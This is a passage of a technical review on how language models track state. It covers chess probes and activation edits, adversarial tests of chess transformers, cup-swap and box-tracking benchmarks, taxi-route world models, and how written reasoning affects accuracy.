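Karvonen tested the chess models by finding a piece that the model was about to move and deleting it from the decoded board. If the piece was the pawn on c2, for example, Karvonen subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2" from the model's activity, left the game record unchanged and had the model choose five moves. If the model relies on that part of its activity, it should now choose moves that are legal without the pawn.

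Over 5,000 positions, the edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent, and the smaller model's from 41.0 to 90.4 per cent. The edits also made the positions of other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen searched for the best edit size for each move, the success rate rose to about 98 per cent, so the editing method probably caused some of the failures.

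Davis and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own model. After a deletion, the model gave an average of 88.8 per cent of its probability to tokens that fitted a legal move on the altered board, compared with 41.0 per cent without the edit. As a control, they also made a random change of the same size, which had almost no effect and left the model's first choice the same 98.75 per cent of the time. A change along the probe's direction therefore affects the model's output much more than an arbitrary one does.

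Random directions may still be too weak a control. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies how a chess transformer represents pinned pieces. Edits along the direction for "pinned" changed the model's evaluation of positions, but a placebo direction for a broader concept than pins made this result harder to interpret. An edit can work by changing something related to the intended fact instead of the fact itself. Removing a pawn and checking exactly which moves remain legal is less open to this objection than looking for a general change in the output.

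Davis and colleagues also found that different move orders that reach the same board produce similar activity, especially in the later layers. However, they compared these games with pairs of unrelated games. Positions that many games reach by different routes probably occur early, when the games also share most of their moves, so some of the similarity may come from the moves rather than the board.

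### Playing badly after random moves

Karvonen's models played much worse when the game began with 20 random moves. From the normal starting position, the larger model scored 69.6 per cent over 5,000 games against Stockfish at its lowest level, roughly 1300 Elo. After random openings it scored 16.7 per cent. The smaller model fell from 49.6 to 15.7 per cent. A tester might conclude that both models had lost track of the board or that the positions no longer contained familiar patterns.

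Karvonen found evidence for another explanation. The models learned to predict human games, and after twenty random moves the best prediction is that the players are weak and will keep playing badly. A probe trained on the models' activity to classify players as weak or strong labelled the players as weak in 99.4 per cent of 4,000 games that opened with random moves.

Karvonen then averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average for weak players. Adding this difference to the activity raised the larger model's score after random openings from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent, and the smaller model's from 15.7 to 31.3. From the normal starting position, the gains were only 2.7 and 5.2 percentage points respectively. Since the edit gave the model no information about the board, the model must have lost much of its strength after random openings by imitating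 weak players.

It did not restore the models' full strength, so unfamiliar positions may still have hurt them. Imitation also explains bad moves better than illegal ones. Weak players lose pieces, but the online games in the training data contain no illegal moves at any skill level, so a model that imitated weak players perfectly would still play legally. A tester measuring state tracking on random positions should therefore count legal moves or correct boards rather than wins.

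### Twenty-four models and five opponents

Balogh and Jelasity searched for games that would make a model go wrong. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence. If W(s) is the set of legal moves after sequence s, and m(s) is the model's choice, soundness requires

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal s that leaves at least one legal move

One counterexample is enough to refute this, and no number of successes on ordinary games can prove it.

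They trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained between 500,000 and 10 million random games each. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the engine Stockfish and 16 million human games from Lichess. Some models learned to predict the next token, while others learned to give equal probability to every legal choice. They trained half the models in each group together with a linear probe at the last layer, so that these models had to learn the board as well as the moves.

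In the main experiment, each run began with ten single moves from the model's own training data. The model then played Black, and White chose its moves in one of five ways:

- at random from the legal moves
- the legal move that the model itself thought most likely
- the legal move that the model thought least likely, a method from Vafa and colleagues
- the legal move that gave the highest probability to some illegal reply
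- the legal move that caused the largest error in the probe's board

On ordinary test games, models trained on the three largest sets chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time. But none of the 24 models was sound, and for most of them, at least one kind of opponent got the model to choose an illegal move in nearly every run.

The model trained on Lichess games to predict the next token was among the hardest to beat. Balogh and Jelasity also tested it after openings of random legal moves. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in an error. The first column is approximate in the last three rows because Balogh and Jelasity list the changes for those rows only to the nearest percentage point.

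| How White chose its moves | 10 familiar moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| Most likely move | 28.7 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |
| Least likely move | about 7 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 37.4 |
| Highest probability of an illegal reply | about 39 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
| Largest error in the probe's board | about 6 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 24.5 |

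These errors include illegal moves and runs in which the model wrongly predicted that the game was over. For random opponents after familiar openings, Balogh and Jelasity attribute 4.9 of the 10.7 percentage points to illegal moves and 2.4 to false endings, which leaves 3.4 unexplained. When White played the moves the model ranked highest, false endings accounted for 21.2 of the 28.7 points and illegal moves for only 3.0. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games ended early, mostly by resignation or an agreed draw, so the model may have been predicting that a player would resign.

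Each run also gives a model many chances to fail. Runs against the random opponent lasted about 50 single moves on average, and the model played half of them. If 4.9 per cent of runs ended in an illegal move, the model moved illegally about once in 500 moves. If all the unexplained failures were illegal moves too, the rate was about once in 300. On ordinary test games, this model moved illegally about once in 670 moves. A random opponent made it less reliable, but by much less than it seems when 99.85 per cent of moves is compared with 89.3 per cent of games.

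The rise to 49.5 per cent is harder to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity take it as a sign that the model never learned the general rules and seemed reliable mainly because it steered games towards familiar positions. But the familiar openings were ten single moves long and the random ones 20 to 60, so unfamiliarity and length increased together. Testing 60-move openings from human games would separate the two effects. Walker and Lyons used games of equal length, so their results are better evidence on this point. Their networks also did worse on random play, though by a much smaller margin.

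Game length clearly affects some of the other models. The training games had at most 150 single moves, and many models that had learned to give all legal moves equal probability became extremely unreliable just beyond that point. The Lichess model of this type failed in 91.4 per cent of runs against a random opponent, but those runs lasted 132 single moves on average, not counting the opening. Such a model is unsound, but its failures are weak evidence of how well it tracks a game of normal length.

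### Whether the decoded board affects the move

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards they decoded had little or no effect on the moves most of their models chose. Part of their evidence comes from an opponent that chose moves to confuse the probe. These moves made the decoded board less accurate, but they caused fewer failures in the Lichess model than random moves did. If the model had relied on the decoded board, they should have caused more.

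They also calculated which small change to the last layer's activity would most increase the probe's error, and which would most increase the error in predicting the next token. In all 24 models, these two changes were in almost perpendicular directions, so the small change that most damages the decoded board hardly affects the prediction.

Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether each illegal move made against the opponent that tried to confuse the probe would have been legal on the decoded board. According to their table's caption, the figures are the share that would have been legal, but according to the text they are the share that were also illegal there. The caption must be right. With a perfect probe, every illegal move would also be illegal on the decoded board, so the share of legal ones would be zero. The figure is 2.3 per cent for the Lichess model whose probe trained with it and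 was almost perfect. Only this reading supports the text's conclusion that the probe was usually right when the model went wrong.

For the ordinary Lichess model the figure is 19.3 per cent, so about four in five of these illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board. The model may still have used the board in choosing them, since a player who knows where every piece is can overlook a pin. In Balogh and Jelasity's classification, the most common errors included attempts to move a piece that couldn't legally move. Attempts to move from an empty square would be clearer signs that the model's board was wrong.

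Their last argument is that training a model together with a probe made it hardly any sounder. The differences were indeed small after familiar openings, where the Lichess model's failure rate against a random opponent fell from 10.7 to 7.5 per cent. But after 60 random moves it fell from 49.5 to 34.3 per cent, and the model with the joint probe did better against all five kinds of opponent. There was only one training run of each kind, so this could be chance, but we would expect it if learning the board helps most in unfamiliar positions.

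The main objection to their conclusion is that they probed only the last layer. The activity there feeds directly into the choice of the next token, and no later layer remains that could turn a board into a move. A model might use its board in the middle layers and keep only a trace of it at the end. Karvonen's edits to one layer at a time in the eight-layer model fit this explanation:

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the altered board (%) |
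|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

The figure was 41.0 per cent without any edit, so changing the last layer did almost nothing, while changing the fifth worked well. An experimenter who looked only at the last layer would have concluded that the board had no effect.

Balogh and Jelasity's probes also had to label each piece as White's or Black's, the kind of label that had given misleading results with the first Othello probes. On the ordinary Lichess model, their probe was right on 97.0 per cent of all squares, but on only 91.8 per cent of those that held a piece or that it labelled as occupied. The probe's errors may therefore explain part of the weak connection, although the connection was also weak for the almost perfect probes trained together with the models.

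Nobody seems to have edited the middle layers of these 24 models, which would be the obvious way to settle whether their decoded boards affect their moves. Other chess models provide strong evidence that a decoded board can affect the move. Balogh and Jelasity's results show that an accurate probe does not guarantee this, and that a model with an almost perfect decoded board can still play illegal moves.

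### Comparing the two methods

| | Behavioural test | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text in and text out | Internal activity, plus many positions with known boards |
| What a pass shows | The model gave a correct answer under these conditions | A simple classifier can recover the board from the activity |
| What a failure shows | An error in reading, tracking, applying rules or writing the answer | This probe did not find the board with these labels at this layer |
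| Main confounds | Prompt, notation, memorised games, imitation of weak play | Empty squares, typical positions, move number, learning by the probe itself |
| Cost | Low for short answers, higher for written reasoning or a search for failures | Modest for a small chess model, higher for a large one |

Both methods need little computing power on small models. Davis and colleagues trained a full set of probes for all 12 layers in about eight hours on a laptop. Balogh and Jelasity tested models trained on 10 million random games, using one data-centre chip. A run took about a second against a random opponent and about half a minute against an opponent that looked for illegal replies. Access is the bigger obstacle, because outsiders can't probe a commercial model whose internal activity is private.

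A behavioural test gives clearer evidence than a probe of whether a system can be relied on to keep the state correct. If a model writes the right FEN line after 60 random moves, it must have worked out the position somehow and used that information to answer. The same is true for a model that reasons in writing, whose record of the board may be partly in its notes. A probe of one layer at one token would capture that record incompletely.

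A probe is cleaner for finding errors that behaviour hides, such as a misplaced rook that the model never tries to move. It reads all 64 squares after every move, and it doesn't depend on whether the model understands a question or can write FEN. It can also help to explain an illegal move:

| Decoded board | Illegal move chosen | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Illegal on the decoded board too | The model misapplied a rule or did not use this board |
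| Wrong | Legal on the decoded board | The model lost track of a piece and acted on the mistake |
| Wrong | Illegal on the decoded board too | The mistake on the board may have had nothing to do with the move |

Editing the board in the middle layers can then help separate the two explanations in the first row. If removing an attacking bishop from the decoded board makes the model stop defending against the check, the model was using the bishop's position. A failure to respond to other checks is then more likely to come from how the model handles the rules.

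Random games are as useful for checking probes as for checking behaviour. A probe trained on human games can learn that a king on g1 usually has a rook beside it on f1, and guess the rook from the king. It would then report the rook even where the model no longer represented it. A tester should therefore train one probe on human games and another on random games, and test both on new games of each kind, matched for length. If only the probe trained on human games fails on random play, the fault is probably in the probe. If both fail on the same squares, and the model also puts the wrong pieces there when it writes out the board, the model itself has probably lost track of the position.

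## State tracking outside chess

Chess has complicated rules, and many of its positions appear in language models' training data. Tracking swapped cups, objects in boxes or taxi routes involves simpler rules for how the state changes, so errors are easier to interpret. Each task needs its own equivalent of random chess positions, and some of these equivalents matter far more than others.

### Swapped cups

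Three cups stand in a row with a ball under the left one. If someone swaps the left and middle cups and then the middle and right cups, the ball ends up on the right. The same two swaps in the opposite order leave it in the middle, so finding the ball requires knowing the order of the swaps as well as how often each one happened. Working out the combined effect of such rearrangements is called composing permutations.

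Each layer of a transformer can do many calculations side by side, but few one after another. Tracking a ball one swap at a time takes as many successive steps as there are swaps, so a long enough sequence needs more layers than the model has. Some tasks have a shortcut. For example, a model can tell whether a light is on after a thousand flips just from whether the number of flips is odd, and it can add up the flips in any order. Rearrangements of three or four objects also break down into simple sums like this, but rearrangements of five do not, which is why the proof by Merrill and colleagues uses five objects.

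They also trained small networks to combine sequences of operations from three sets, each with 60 operations. The first set consisted of rearrangements of five objects. In the second, order mattered but there was a shortcut, and in the third, order made no difference. A single-layer recurrent network learned all three at every length. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences whenever order mattered, even when there was a shortcut. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) later proved that an idealised transformer can carry out every shortcut of this type, so the difficulty may be in learning them.

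But a model doesn't have to follow the swaps in order. It can combine eight swaps into four pairs, the four pairs into two groups, and the two groups into one overall rearrangement. That takes three rounds instead of eight, and seven rounds are enough for 128 swaps. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li and colleagues found that transformers learn something very similar. They trained models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects to predict the correct order after every step. Each additional layer let a model handle sequences about twice as long. The researchers found no sign that any model worked through the rearrangements one by one.

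Some of the models also used a partial shortcut, which was to track whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Every swap turns an even arrangement into an odd one or the reverse, so this rules out half the possible answers. Models that relied on the shortcut tended to do worse on long sequences than those that didn't. Both types were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences and then got much worse within a few more steps.

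A model that combines cup swaps in groups can give the right final order without computing most of the orders in between. It would rightly pass a behavioural test of state tracking, even though it doesn't follow the cups one swap at a time as a person watching them would.

This task has no equivalent of a famous chess opening, because models normally train on random sequences. The length of a test sequence can be unfamiliar, though. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated the limits of transformers on sequences longer than those in training. Those results don't show that a transformer fails at the lengths it was trained on.

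The *Fine-Grained Hierarchy* paper's benchmark, StateBench, separates the difficulty of the updates from their number. It uses four kinds of update, shown here as computer code:

| Kind of update | Example | What the final value of x depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | `let x = 4` | The only value x ever gets |
| New value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The last value given to x |
| Change to the old value | `x = x + 5` | Every change to x |
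| Swap | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Every swap that affects the value x ends up with |

The benchmark generates a problem with swaps and derives the easier versions from it, for example by replacing a swap with the values it would have produced. All four versions have the same number of variables, with updates in the same places. They are more closely matched than the game and random positions used in chess research, though they differ in the transition rule rather than familiarity.

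In one experiment, small networks trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates were tested on sequences of up to 64,000. At the training lengths, transformers learned the two easiest kinds of update but never fully learned swaps. Gated DeltaNet, one of the recurrent networks that Walker and Lyons tested on chess, handled every kind except swaps perfectly at all lengths.

### Objects in boxes and stories

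In 2023, Kim and Schuster introduced a test in which a text lists the contents of several boxes and then describes changes to them. A small example is: "The key is in Box 1 and the lamp is in Box 2. Move the lamp to Box 1. Remove the key from Box 1. Box 1 contains". The answer is the lamp. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes the full task as having seven boxes and up to twelve changes. If no change affects a box, copying the opening description gives the right answer, so the researchers analyse those cases separately.

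Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, recount that early models trained only on ordinary text failed a tracking test that used a list of numbered boxes, even with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, which was also trained on code, was the first to succeed. They suspected that the format was partly to blame, because such a list is more like a program than a story. In their own test, someone tidies a room, puts a key in a basket, finds a photo there, and moves both to other places. The reader then has to say where the key is, or choose between two continuations of the story.

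Pythia, an openly available model, needed 410 million parameters to choose the right continuation about as often as people did. The 43 people in that analysis averaged 79.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were almost perfect. The comparison with people is rough, because people had at most 40 seconds to read each story, while a transformer can go back to any word as it answers.

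Drożdż and Heilbron also replaced the objects in the stories, which is the closest this test comes to using a random chess position. In some stories the character put away a "kel" or a "pothlard" instead of a key or a postcard. In others the character put away a volcano or happiness. The models assigned the stories with nonsense words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower than the ordinary stories. Yet accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that on the ordinary stories for every family of models.

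This is good evidence that the models were not guessing from which objects usually go in which places. But in every question-and-answer example the paper prints, the object is in the last place the story links it to, so a model can answer by finding that place without working through the earlier moves. In StateBench's terms, these are updates that give a new value, the second-easiest kind. A nonsense word also changes only what an object is called, which is more like playing chess with unfamiliar piece symbols than putting the pieces on random squares.

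Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that unusual events cause models much more trouble than unusual objects. They first probed Code Llama 13B just before it named the contents of a box. One set of probes predicted where each object was, and another predicted only whether it was in the box in question. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30 per cent of the time (chance is about 12 per cent), and the second nearly 90 per cent (chance is about 50 per cent). So the model seems to gather the facts about one box when asked about it, without keeping a record of all seven.

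Chess models differ in that probes can decode the whole board from them, probably because almost any piece might move next, so the model needs the whole board ready after every move. A model reading a text about boxes may need to know about only one of them, at the end.

Tang and colleagues also found that Code Llama marks a removed object as gone without tying the mark to a particular box. This works in the original test because each object is in only one box. They predicted three situations where this method would fail and wrote 300 texts for each. The table gives the percentage of answers that wrongly left the object out.

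| Situation | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box it isn't in | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56 | 27 |
| The text removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62 | 1 |

The first situation resembles an illegal move, so a tester has to decide how the state should change, if at all. Tang and colleagues assume that it doesn't change, but a model might reasonably take the sentence as a correction of the earlier text. The other two situations are clearer evidence because nothing impossible happens in them. When the researchers erased the mark from the model's activity, the missing object came back in 24 to 74 per cent of the failures, depending on the situation and the model, so the mark was at least partly responsible for the failures.

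Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do. The result still matters for test design, because the shortcut always gave the right answer on the original texts, and testing with more of them would not have exposed it.

Wording alone can also affect performance. StateBench presents each problem in six ways, including computer code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms. The smallest pretrained models almost always recalled fixed values when these appeared as "magic numbers" scattered through an essay, a format borrowed from a well-known benchmark. They scored close to chance when the same values appeared as spreadsheet entries. Because the values never changed, much of this gap must come from difficulty reading the text.

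### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, and the transition rule is the map.

One model learned from shortest routes, another from nearly shortest routes, and a third from random routes. All three chose a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

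Two further tests compare what a model allows after different routes. On a regular street grid, a driver who goes north and then east arrives at the same corner as one who goes east and then north. If both drivers have the same destination, they are in the same state. In the sequence compression test, such a pair of routes scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise.

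The sequence distinction test uses routes that end in different states. Suppose a street leads north from one corner but not from another. "North" is then a true difference between them, and a longer list of directions can be one too, if it is legal from only one corner. The two scores are

recall = true differences that the model also makes ÷ all true differences

precision = differences the model makes that are true ÷ all differences the model makes

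Vafa and colleagues also forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the model then had to continue to the destination. The last four columns give the percentage of valid routes at different detour probabilities.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
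| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The drop from 99 to 69 per cent means that the model failed on almost every trip with a detour. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about 68 per cent of trips (0.99³⁸) would have none. The model had learned to give excellent directions along the usual kinds of routes, but had little ability to recover when it left them.

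Detours test this model on unfamiliar material, as random moves do in chess. The model trained on random routes is used to random turns, so its good results don't come from a test on unfamiliar material. It was also much bigger than the shortest-route model and had a training set about 30 times as large, so its advantage can't all come from the variety of its routes.

The random-route model also shows that a poor map doesn't always lead to poor directions. It completed 97 per cent of trips even when half its turns were random. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Scattered errors alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan.

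The compression test may exaggerate the problem in practice. In the main results, a model counts as allowing a turn if it gives that turn a probability above 1 per cent. If "north" gets 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after the other, the pair fails, though the model would almost never choose north after either. The reconstructed map doesn't depend on these small differences, so it is better evidence that the model's map is wrong.

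A probe alone would not have revealed most of this. In the random-route model, the probe identified the current intersection correctly 99 per cent of the time, but the model got only half of the compression pairs right. The model's activity therefore contained the taxi's location, but its predictions still depended on the route the taxi had taken.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. A model trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves. A model trained on tournament games did poorly on the tests and failed as soon as the forced moves began. They gave general language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one answer but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often judged new statements differently after two sets of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements.

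Later studies trained the taxi models differently. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gave the model a training target beyond the next token, and the model reached a compression score of 0.71 on the random routes. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) had models predict several tokens at once. Compression improved, but the models became slightly worse at telling different states apart. Transformers therefore don't have to produce incoherent maps, and part of the incoherence comes from training them to predict only the next turn.

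In a later study, published in 2025, Vafa and other colleagues asked whether models can learn a law of nature from sequences. According to Drożdż and Heilbron's summary, models trained on the paths of planets did not recover Newton's mechanics. Failing to learn this general transition rule is different from losing track of where a planet is.

### Writing the state down

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how much written reasoning helps a model keep track of swapped objects. They placed named objects in different locations, described a series of swaps, and asked where the objects were. The table shows how often Gemma 4 26B was right when it answered immediately about four objects. Each column covers 48 histories.

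| Question | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 4 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is an object that the last swap moved? | 100% | 88% | 75% | 52% |
| Where is an object that never moved? | 100% | 98% | 31% | 17% |
| What did the last swap do? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Where is an object, if the prompt gives the current state? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The last two questions are controls for reading the text and answering from a known state. Because the model did well on both, most of its errors must come from updating the state. The result for objects that never moved is the strangest, since copying their starting places from the text would have given a perfect score.

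Dai and Fan then compared 13 models with their reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, 12 of them could follow longer histories, and the median increase was 4.6-fold. But reasoning generally didn't help models count a long row of identical letters, where the median change across 77 comparisons was zero. Dai and Fan suggest that the notes a model writes while reasoning help only when it can connect them to a place in the text. It can do this with "After the third swap, the key is in the kitchen", but not with "30 letters so far", because every letter looks the same. Chess moves are mostly different from one another and usually numbered, so notes should help with chess as they do with swaps.

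In another experiment, the researchers gave Gemma a history with two swaps and replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a history in which the first swap was different. They left the text unchanged. When Gemma answered immediately, it often placed objects where they would have been in the other history. The researchers took 40 cases in which this had happened and let Gemma reason in writing. It went back to the text, applied both swaps in order, and gave the correct location in 38 of the 39 complete answers. Since written reasoning can correct a wrong internal state, a correct answer after such reasoning doesn't show that the model tracked the state in a single pass.

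Models also need room to write their notes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) gave models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, 512,000-token descriptions of cups being swapped. The models ran at a medium reasoning setting and were told not to use code. On this and two similar tasks, they often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing. Reasoning models had about 16,000 extra tokens for their notes. If each swap takes ten tokens to describe, the text contains about 50,000 swaps, and the model can write about one token for every three of them. A failure under these conditions doesn't show that the model would fail if it could write down every step.

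StateBench found limits at shorter lengths in newer models. It tested whether Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash could give the final state after a series of updates. All four did well when each update gave a variable a fixed or new value. When updates changed old values or swapped them, accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The easier problems come from the same source and are similar in length, so the models struggled to combine the updates, not to read long texts.

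The benchmark typically uses 15 to 25 tokens per update, so those lengths correspond to roughly 400 to 4,000 updates, compared with 80 in a forty-move chess game. These failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the same models can follow an ordinary game, and stronger evidence about agents that must track thousands of changes.
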